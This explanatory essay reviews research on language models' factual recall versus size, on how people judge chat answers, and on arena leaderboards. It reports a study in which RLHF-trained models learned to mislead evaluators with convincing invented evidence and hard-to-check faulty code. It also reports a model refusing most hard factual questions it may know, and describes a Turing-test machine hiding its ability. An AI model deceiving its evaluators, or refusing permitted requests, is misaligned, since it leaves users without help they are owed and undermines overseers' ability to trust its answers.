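At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters can hold 2 billion bits, enough for at most about 220 million founding years at 9 bits each. The real ceiling is lower, because a year is useless unless the model also stores which institution it belongs to. By Allen-Zhu and Li's formula, storing N names drawn at random from N₀ possible ones takes about log₂(N₀/N) bits per name. With 100 billion possible names, each name takes about 10 bits, and the ceiling falls to roughly 100 million institutions.

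Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store everything in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Yet LLaMA-7B correctly answered only 17% of the Wikipedia-style questions in Natural Questions.

Their other experiments suggest why. When each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter. When they also mixed in seven parts useless text for every part biography, the useful knowledge stored fell by a further factor of 20. If the same factors applied to the billion-parameter model, its ceiling of 220 million founding years would drop below 6 million, even before counting names. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. Real training data includes many facts that appear far fewer than 100 times, among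 a lot of text that contains no facts.

### Recall and model size

If facts take up space, larger models should store more of them, and the difference should be greatest for facts that smaller models have no room for. Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Many of the harder ones came from Wikidata, a public database, and asked when a university, bridge or sports club was founded. Others named a computer scientist and asked for the person's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author.

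Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing ability, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier held questions that none of the six answered correctly. Li then removed ambiguous questions and gave the remaining 1,311 to 93 models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters.

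Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). A tenfold increase added 30 points in the fourth tier, but only 7 in the easiest, where most models do well, and 2 in the hardest, where nearly all do badly. As item response theory would predict, a question about an obscure fact separates models best when it is near the limit of what they can answer.

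Part of this neat relationship comes from how Li selected the questions. Li discarded about 15% of the candidates because a smaller sorting model had answered correctly and a larger one had not, and five of the six sorting models were among the 93 models. But SimpleQA, a factual-recall test that other researchers wrote for another purpose, gave an R² of 0.90 across ten models. In a separate study of scholarly references, discussed below, the R² was 0.79 across sixteen models.

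Li also used release dates to check whether newer models knew more than older ones of the same size, and whether they scored higher on several established benchmarks. For the benchmarks, Li used scores that developers had published. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Test | Models | R² with the logarithm of size | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 points |
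| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, models of a given size improved by about 24 points a year, though preparation for the test may explain some of that. On Li's questions, a slightly larger set of 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 gained 0.13 points a month, which was indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). Slow progress remains possible, since the top of that interval is 4 points a year, about as much as a model gains by growing to 1.8 times its size. Reasoning has clearly improved much faster. A small model released this year may therefore write and reason like a much larger one from a few years ago without knowing many more facts than its predecessors of the same size.

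Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the first version of the study and found two serious problems. The code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, which inflated the scores of small models that guessed a lot. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. The 0.910 above comes from a revised version that addresses both problems. Sturb and LawrenceC still found no trend over time in any of the variations they tried.

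Li's estimates of the undisclosed sizes of closed models did not hold up. The first version put GPT-5.5 at nearly 10 trillion parameters, and corrections by Sturb and LawrenceC reduced this to about 1.5 trillion. The revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even for models of known size, the 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. Recall can usually distinguish models that differ tenfold in size, but not reliably those that differ twofold.

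### Why models remember common facts

Size does not determine which facts a model knows. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Predictable Confabulations* using scholarly references. These make a good test because any model can learn that a reference consists of authors, a year, a title and a journal, but whether a particular paper exists is an arbitrary fact.

The researchers asked models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked each reference against databases, and another model rated its relevance. Together these gave a quality score between 0 and 1. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, but the others compared its results with human ratings and found that it had not classified any invented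 references as real.

The main analysis covered 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the formula

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. For climate change, the formula predicts a quality of 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For rural school dropout, it predicts 0.04 and 0.35. Size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and topic frequency explains another 18%.

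Smith and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of signal and interference:

1. Inside a model, each concept corresponds to a direction in a space with many dimensions.
2. A model learns about far more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition.
3. Because of the overlap, retrieving one concept also brings up traces of others, which act as noise.
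4. A larger model has more dimensions, so its directions overlap less. The typical overlap between two random directions is about 0.1 in a space of 100 dimensions and 0.01 in a space of 10,000.
5. Each appearance of a fact in training strengthens its own signal. The model recalls the fact when the signal is stronger than the noise.

On this account, small models should recall only famous papers, and larger ones should also recall more obscure ones. The researchers found this pattern in Llama 3.1. The real papers that the 8-billion-parameter version recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

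The smallest models produced the form of a reference with almost none of the content. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B cited an author called Smith on all 24 topics.

The good fit does not prove that interference is the mechanism. A simple limit on storage, with common facts taking priority, would produce much the same pattern, and Smith and colleagues claim only that their data are consistent with interference. They also had no access to the models' training data. Allen-Zhu and Li provide stronger evidence that repetition causes recall, because they controlled how often each fact appeared.

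Whether a model gets a fact right probably depends on how often the fact appears in the training text, not on how famous its subject is. Li compared questions about the names of places and institutions with questions about their founding years. For obscure ones, models answered 30% of the name questions and 26% of the year questions correctly. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Models were more accurate on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' coverage on Wikipedia would predict, perhaps because bibliographies are full of journal names and dates. They did worse than predicted on the founding years of towns, which tend to appear only in the history section of an article.

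Models also made many confident errors on questions about years, where any four-digit number in the right period looks plausible. They gave a wrong year in 37% to 47% of cases, but a wrong capital city in fewer than 1%.

### What recall scores leave out

A low recall score can reflect caution instead of ignorance, because Li counts refusals as wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On Li's scale, that drop would suggest a model about twenty times smaller. But the older model refused to answer 15% of fifth-tier questions, and the newer one refused 85%. Sonnet 4 may well know many of the facts it declined to give, though the test can't establish that. For models that refuse often, the score is best read as a minimum estimate of what they know.

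Training also makes models of the same size differ. In the study by Smith and colleagues, Llama models did better than their size predicted, Gemma and Qwen models did worse, and some pairs of equal size differed by as much as 0.23 in quality. Estimates based only on Li's questions would put Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion. Anyone choosing between two models should therefore test what they recall rather than infer it from their size.

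Stored knowledge is also only one part of capability. GPT-4.1 scored 77.2% on Li's recall questions and GPT-5 Pro scored 77.0%, although OpenAI built GPT-5 Pro to work through harder problems at length. Across the 30 models Li tested with and without extended reasoning before the answer, reasoning raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average and didn't help in the hardest tier. Reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact it has half learned, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Only problems that take several steps to solve would reveal the difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Pro.

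## How people judge an answer in conversation

The second premise of the argument is that people in conversation seldom check whether a model's claims are true. Most experiments measure how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones, not how often they look things up in everyday use. They suggest that readers do judge whether a reply is true, but partly by its tone and length.

### How an impression forms

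The user chooses the topic, and often it involves few facts to check. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) examined 50 random conversations from PRISM, a collection of chats between language models and crowd workers in 75 countries. Most were about recommendations, such as recipes or cities to visit, or about emotional, political and moral questions. The researchers found only 12 replies that made factual claims. In the other conversations, a weak model could do well without knowing much.

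The user also sees only a few replies, too few to rank models of similar ability even for someone who checks them all.

Readers notice an answer's tone, length and layout immediately, and these can affect how they judge the rest of it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to check models' replies for ten kinds of error. They included some replies that the same model had written for a different prompt. The workers marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than the other replies, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide whether a reply is good and then judge its details accordingly.

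Readers check the content last, if they check it at all. Some already know the answer, but people often ask because they don't, and looking it up takes time. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed themselves up to 30 minutes per claim when they checked the PRISM replies, far longer than most users would spend. They also found false statistics that reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica repeat, so a quick search could have seemed to confirm them.

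### Assertive answers

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd workers mark errors in 900 replies and another group rate the same replies for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, either because raters didn't mind them or didn't notice them.

A second experiment tested whether tone affects what readers notice. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors in 1,500 of these replies. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 replies themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out replies in which the model refused to answer.

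| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, according to crowd workers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers reported fewer errors in assertive replies than in cautious ones, while the researchers found more. The researchers' increase, from 12.5% to 24.6%, could be chance, since there were only about 60 replies in each style. But the crowd workers reported errors in just 2.2% of the assertive replies, and the gap between that and the researchers' 24.6% is much too large to be chance. Complex language had no such effect on the crowd workers, so not every sign of learning misleads readers.

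The cautious replies probably contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers were also testing their own hypothesis, so they were not neutral judges. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence for the second premise. The crowd workers were paid and told to check facts, but they still reported far fewer errors than careful checking found, and someone chatting casually has less reason to check.

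### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each participant saw 40 questions from MMLU or a trivia test, along with the model's answers and explanations. The researchers chose questions on which the models' own confidence varied widely, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right.

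The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The probabilities the models assigned internally to their answers scored between 75% and 78%. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey.

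The researchers then varied the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Across all the models, people trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

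People responded sensibly to statements of uncertainty. When the researchers looked only at cases where the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, readers were better at recognising wrong answers. Tone can therefore be useful evidence, but only if developers train models to sound unsure when they are likely to be wrong.

Recognising a doubtful answer did not help people replace it with a better one. Participants also answered the MMLU questions themselves, and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The researchers told participants in the trivia experiments not to look anything up, so these results measure what people can learn from reading alone.

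People may be harder to sway in other circumstances. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,500 pairs of replies from a dataset of human preferences. When only one reply in a pair was structured, for example as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. But a structured reply may also be better in other ways, so the researchers had a language model rewrite replies to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible.

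On average, these additions made people slightly less likely to prefer a reply (a correlation of −0.12) but made reward models, programs trained to predict human preferences, more likely to prefer it (0.36). Lists were an exception, as people largely shared the reward models' strong preference for them. Padding and flattery are probably easier to spot next to a plainer version, which people using an ordinary chat assistant don't have.

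### From one answer to the next

People also use the answers they have seen to predict how a model will do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such predictions. Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, whose creators chose tasks that models did poorly on.

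For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They generalised more readily from failure than from success. In a statistical model fitted to the survey, the probability of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Judging from one answer whether someone will get other questions right works fairly well with people, since someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do basic arithmetic. Language models are less predictable. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about how much of any extra income people spend, but then got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of which football players had swapped positions in one problem, but made a mistake in another that was worded almost identically. In both cases, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the second question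 right.

A more capable model can make more mistakes in use if people expect it to do things it can't. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. If users see it do multivariable calculus and trust it with all mathematics, it will make mistakes on single-variable problems. The first model avoids these mistakes because nobody asks it to do calculus.

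To find out whether real models mislead people in this way, the researchers predicted people's revised estimates for many pairs of questions and compared them with the actual results of eight models. They scored each prediction with the formula

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's estimate of its chance of success, and α sets how heavily the model's failures count. They averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, the score suits someone who will use the model if it seems more than 50% likely to be right, and with α = 99, someone who requires 99%.

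GPT-4 had the highest score for the first user (0.569) and the lowest for the second (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are serious. The evidence that GPT-4 is worse than the others in the high-stakes case is thin, because the other seven models scored between 0.381 and 0.392 and the researchers used only 500 pairs of questions. The scores themselves are more informative than the ranking. When α is 99, they depend almost entirely on the questions that the model gets wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people would give any of the eight models roughly a 60% chance on questions it was going to fail.

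These estimates describe people who had seen a single answer, and the survey dates from 2024. Regular users may have since learned more about where models fail, so Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey over time.

### Training that raises approval

Readers' judgements also shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, developers train a reward model on people's ratings and then adjust the chat model to earn high scores from it. If people give high ratings to answers that merely look right, the training can make wrong answers more convincing.

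Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge a model's work on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. In both tasks, participants earned more money for correct verdicts.

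The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model based on ratings for this task and the other using a reward model based on arena votes. For programming, they imitated a hurried human check by rewarding programs that passed two simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
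|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task ratings | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. With the reward based on task ratings, readers reached the wrong verdict 42.9% of the time before training and 58.5% afterwards, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

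Training had made the answers harder to fault, and the evaluators had not become careless. Readers used the full three minutes with both the untrained and the trained model, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The untrained reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so students relied more on their own few tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One faulty program passed every test that a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them, but its fault was easy to find.

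Both models had only 7 billion parameters. Three minutes is also too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully, so a user with more time might catch more errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers now train many reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, which may reduce the effect, but models such as DeepSeek-R1 also train on human preferences.

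### The Turing test

The Turing test is the extreme case of judging by conversation, because the judge has no other evidence. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a variation on a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman. A machine takes the man's place, and the test is whether the judge guesses wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that a separate prediction Turing made, about machines around the year 2000, is the source of the figures in the rule many people remember, that a machine must fool 30% of judges in five minutes.

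A program with little knowledge can seem human. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which picked out keywords in what a user typed and turned the user's words into questions, like a psychotherapist. People came to see it as a candidate for the Turing test, although Weizenbaum objected.

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego tested modern models in a three-party version of the Turing test. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. Some of the models received a prompt that told them what kind of person to imitate. With this prompt, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Llama-3.1-405B 56% of the time. A machine that behaved exactly like a person would be picked half the time, so GPT-4.5's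 higher rate shows that it fitted the judges' idea of a human better than the real people did.

Judges took the models for people much less often without the persona prompt. The prompt does not change a model's parameters, so GPT-4.5 had the same stored knowledge with or without it. Judges took ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, for a person in 23% of its games and GPT-4o, without a persona, in 21%, although GPT-4o could answer about half the questions in a test of graduate-level science.

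Passing the Turing test can require a machine to hide what it can do. In Turing's own example, the machine pauses for about 30 seconds before giving a wrong answer to an addition problem. An instant, correct answer might have revealed that it was a machine.

The result is still evidence that GPT-4.5 has a good command of language and can follow instructions, because keeping up a persona while a stranger asks questions takes both. It also did better than Llama with the same kind of prompt. The result also shows that people can't rely on conversation to detect a machine, which matters for online fraud. Earlier models were already hard to detect. *Who are you?* describes a game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games with bots.

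*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model has since passed the three-party test in Finland as well. The paper argues that this result matters less than which signs of humanness the judges relied on and whether the same model would pass in other social settings.

### When readers catch errors

People who know a subject can learn a good deal about a model by talking to it about that subject. One PRISM participant, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing and challenging a model until it made something up. The expert already knew the answers, so the conversation worked like a small test with an answer key.

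Other participants had more trouble. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 12 replies that made factual claims and found at least one error in 9 of them. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors. Two users chose the option with the most mistakes. Yet the 1,500 respondents to the PRISM survey asked for truthfulness more often than any other trait, with 49% mentioning it.

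Twelve replies are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 91%. The conversations also date from late 2023, so the rate is weak evidence about current models. The two poor choices show that people can prefer a less accurate reply, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were not measurably better at judging the model's answers. This doesn't contradict the example of the comics expert, because the researchers counted people as more knowledgeable if they expected to get just over half the questions right. Time and care may matter as much as expertise. Hosking and colleagues found several times as many factual errors as their crowd workers did, although their own expertise was in language processing and the replies covered topics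 ranging from news to household tasks.

Strong prior beliefs can also lead a reader to reject a correct answer. Another PRISM participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the model's accurate replies as propaganda. Even experts have an advantage only in their own field, and the person who caught the mistake about Italian comics might have needed to look up the facts about vaccines.

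## What large numbers of user votes measure

Pooling many readers' impressions should make them better evidence, because thousands of people ask about far more subjects than one person can, and a single lapse has little effect on the result. Arena is the best-known website built on this idea. Researchers based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. They later renamed it LMArena and then Arena, and it is now a company.

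### How votes become ratings

On the Chatbot Arena site, a visitor types any prompt and receives replies from two models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one reply, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes compared a single reply from each model.

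Ranking models by how often they win would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating and predicts results from the difference between ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is A's rating minus B's, and the 400 comes from a scale used in chess. The curve has the same shape as the one in item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

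If A leads B by 50 points, A's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 57%, so voters would still prefer B's reply about 43 times in 100. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 to 91%. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would change none of these predictions, so a rating describes a model only in relation to the others.

Arena also publishes an interval around each rating, and these intervals show that a model's rank can be very uncertain. In Chiang and colleagues' analysis of 213,576 votes, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly first, but Claude 2.1 could have been anywhere from 6th to 18th.

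### The case for arena votes

Chiang and colleagues built the site because they saw several weaknesses in fixed tests with answer keys. The questions can leak into training data and rarely resemble the open-ended requests that people make. Many useful tasks, such as writing a letter, also have no single right answer. On Arena, users write new prompts every day, so a developer can't just have a model memorise the test. The prompts also come from people's own interests and work. Chiang and colleagues found 600 subject groups among them, from poetry to database queries, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. Voters don't know which models they are judging, so a company's reputation can't influence their votes.

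Some of these prompts separate models better than others. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several subjects, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. Requests for film recommendations, like easy test questions that both models get right, do little to separate the two, so the gap between two models' ratings depends partly on what users ask.

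The founders also checked votes against expert opinion. They took 160 comparisons for each of two pairs of models and had graduate students at Berkeley judge the same replies without knowing which model wrote them. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters agree with each expert | Experts agree with each other | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, voters | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, each expert |
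|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 73% and 78% | 90% | 81% | 89% and 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% | 76% | 83% and 89% |

Voters and experts clearly agreed on the better model, but its lead was smaller among voters. Its win rate was 81% with voters, which is a lead of about 250 points on Arena's scale, and averaged 88% with experts, a lead of about 350. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in agreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

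The table is weaker evidence that individual votes are right. GPT-4 Turbo won so often that a voter and an expert would have agreed on many comparisons by chance. Ignoring ties, if one person picked it at random 81% of the time and another 88% of the time, they would agree on about 74% of the comparisons with Llama. That is close to the 73% and 78% in the table. In the comparisons with GPT-3.5, the observed agreement was further above chance. Both pairs of models were also very unequal, whereas the order at the top of a leaderboard depends on votes between nearly equal models.

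Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, reported that it disagreed with 52% of 500 arena votes it read. The company has a commercial interest in the result, and readers will often disagree when two replies are close in quality, so the figure should carry little weight.

### Random error and shared bias

More votes reduce random error, just as more questions do on a benchmark. With 100 votes between two equal models, the win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or 70 rating points. With 10,000 votes, the margin is 1 percentage point, or 7 rating points. Voters who click at random have little effect on the result. If a fifth of voters did so, a 50-point lead (a 57% win rate) would shrink to 40 points (about 56%), but with enough votes the better model would still come out ahead.

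Errors that voters share don't average out as votes accumulate. Suppose models A and B give equally good answers, but voters like A's layout enough that it wins 53% of the time. After 100 votes, chance could easily explain A's lead. After 10,000 votes, the interval for A's win rate runs from 52% to 54%, and A has a secure lead of about 21 rating points. The extra votes make the rating a more precise measure of what voters prefer, but not a better measure of capability.

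Comparing two replies side by side removes some shared errors. A voter in a bad mood will judge both replies harshly, which has little effect on which one wins. But a bias distorts the ranking when it favours one reply over the other.

### Voters who became harder to please

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied a bias that comparisons can remove. Users often complain that a chat assistant has become worse. Sometimes the developer has changed the model, but users' expectations may also have risen. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues used only votes on pairs of models that did not change, such as dated versions that a developer promises not to alter and models with fixed, downloadable parameters. This left 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They then compared votes on each pair only with earlier or later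 votes on the same pair.

For the same pair, the share of voters who marked both replies as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen of the pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Harder prompts do not seem to explain the rise, which was 1.63 points a month after the researchers adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and 1.30 points a month on easy, single-turn English prompts. Voters who stayed for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so the rise did not come only from harsher people joining the site. Newcomers also started out harsher the later they arrived. The researchers identified voters by network address, so they may have counted several people who shared a connection as one voter.

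Among votes for one reply or the other in 2024, the stronger model's share showed no trend over seven months, with an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points either way. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same months. The stronger model's share did fall in 2023, but the site had few votes then.

An absolute measure of satisfaction would have missed most of the progress between May 2023 and August 2024. An average model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. Yet voters across the site marked both replies as bad in 19.4% of comparisons at the start and 20.6% at the end. Someone who feels that a familiar model has declined may therefore be comparing it with better ones they have used since. The data can't show whether voters expected more or noticed more flaws, and the trend may have changed since the data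 ended in August 2024.

### Formatting, vocabulary and style control

A taste for bold text does not cancel out in the same way, because one reply may have much more of it than the other. Arena tries to correct for such tastes with style control, which adds measures of length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

β_A and β_B are the two models' ratings before rescaling, and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns a number into a probability. Each Δ measures, in standard deviations, how much more of a feature, such as bold text, A's reply has than B's. Each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The program estimates the ratings and the γ values together from the votes.

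Suppose model A leads model B by 50 points, and A's replies typically have one standard deviation more bold text than B's. If that much more bold text goes with 11% higher odds of winning, which is equivalent to 18 points, style control would reduce A's lead to 32 points.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) applied this method to Compar:IA, an arena the French government opened to the public in October 2024. They analysed 137,293 votes in which a French-speaking user had preferred one reply, and ranked 116 models. For each vote, they reconstructed the text the user had seen when voting. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.

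When the researchers analyzed the formatting features together, bold text had the strongest link with winning. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning, compared with 9.1% for headings and 6.6% for lists. They then added length and several measures of language, which left 127,092 votes with complete data. The figure for bold text fell to 11.0%, and the one for lists became too small to distinguish from chance. Greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds. The strongest reliable link was with variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words. One standard deviation more variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds, equivalent to a win rate of 54% instead of 50%.

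These effects on a single vote are modest, but they add up when a model formats all its replies the same way. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

The adjusted ranking did not agree better with independent tests, though it may look more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes, including GPQA Diamond and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives rank correlations for four of the seven; a correlation of 1 would mean an identical order.

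| Benchmark | Models in common | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with each of the seven benchmarks. Any of these differences could be due to chance, and the comparisons leave out some of the models that moved furthest, including GPT-5.3. But the results don't support the idea that removing style reveals capability.

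A likely reason is that good models also tend to present their answers well. Models that used more formatting had higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), and a longer answer may win because it is more complete. Subtracting everything associated with formatting and length then removes some quality along with any bias. Researchers can't tell from the votes alone how much of each there is. They would have to change the formatting while keeping the content the same. The rewriting experiment in the previous section came close to this and found that people prefer lists.

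The raw correlations of about 0.7 show that votes and benchmarks largely agree about which models are better across a few dozen models of very different ability. The correlations are much less informative about two models next to each other on the leaderboard, where a difference in formatting can outweigh a small difference in ability.

Formatting also mattered less in longer conversations. In the full analysis, the link between bold text and winning was 15.8% for votes after one turn and 3.1% for votes after several, while the link between vocabulary and winning barely changed. About 89% of the votes came after a single turn. People who continue a conversation may learn more about the models, but they also choose to continue for their own reasons, so the comparison does not prove that longer conversations make people less susceptible to formatting.

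### Llama 4 Maverick and the dispute over private testing

If voters reward a style, developers can train for it. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score that put it second on LMArena's leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and its replies were long, chatty and full of emoji. Developers could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the site. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

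Both ranks may have correctly recorded what voters preferred. The two versions had the same name and presumably shared most of their training, so a gap of 30 places suggests how much post-training for conversation can change a model's rank. Because of that gap, developers could learn little from the published rank about the version they could use.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site shortly before the Llama 4 release. It also found that Google and Amazon had tested several models privately, and that developers did not have to publish all the scores. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

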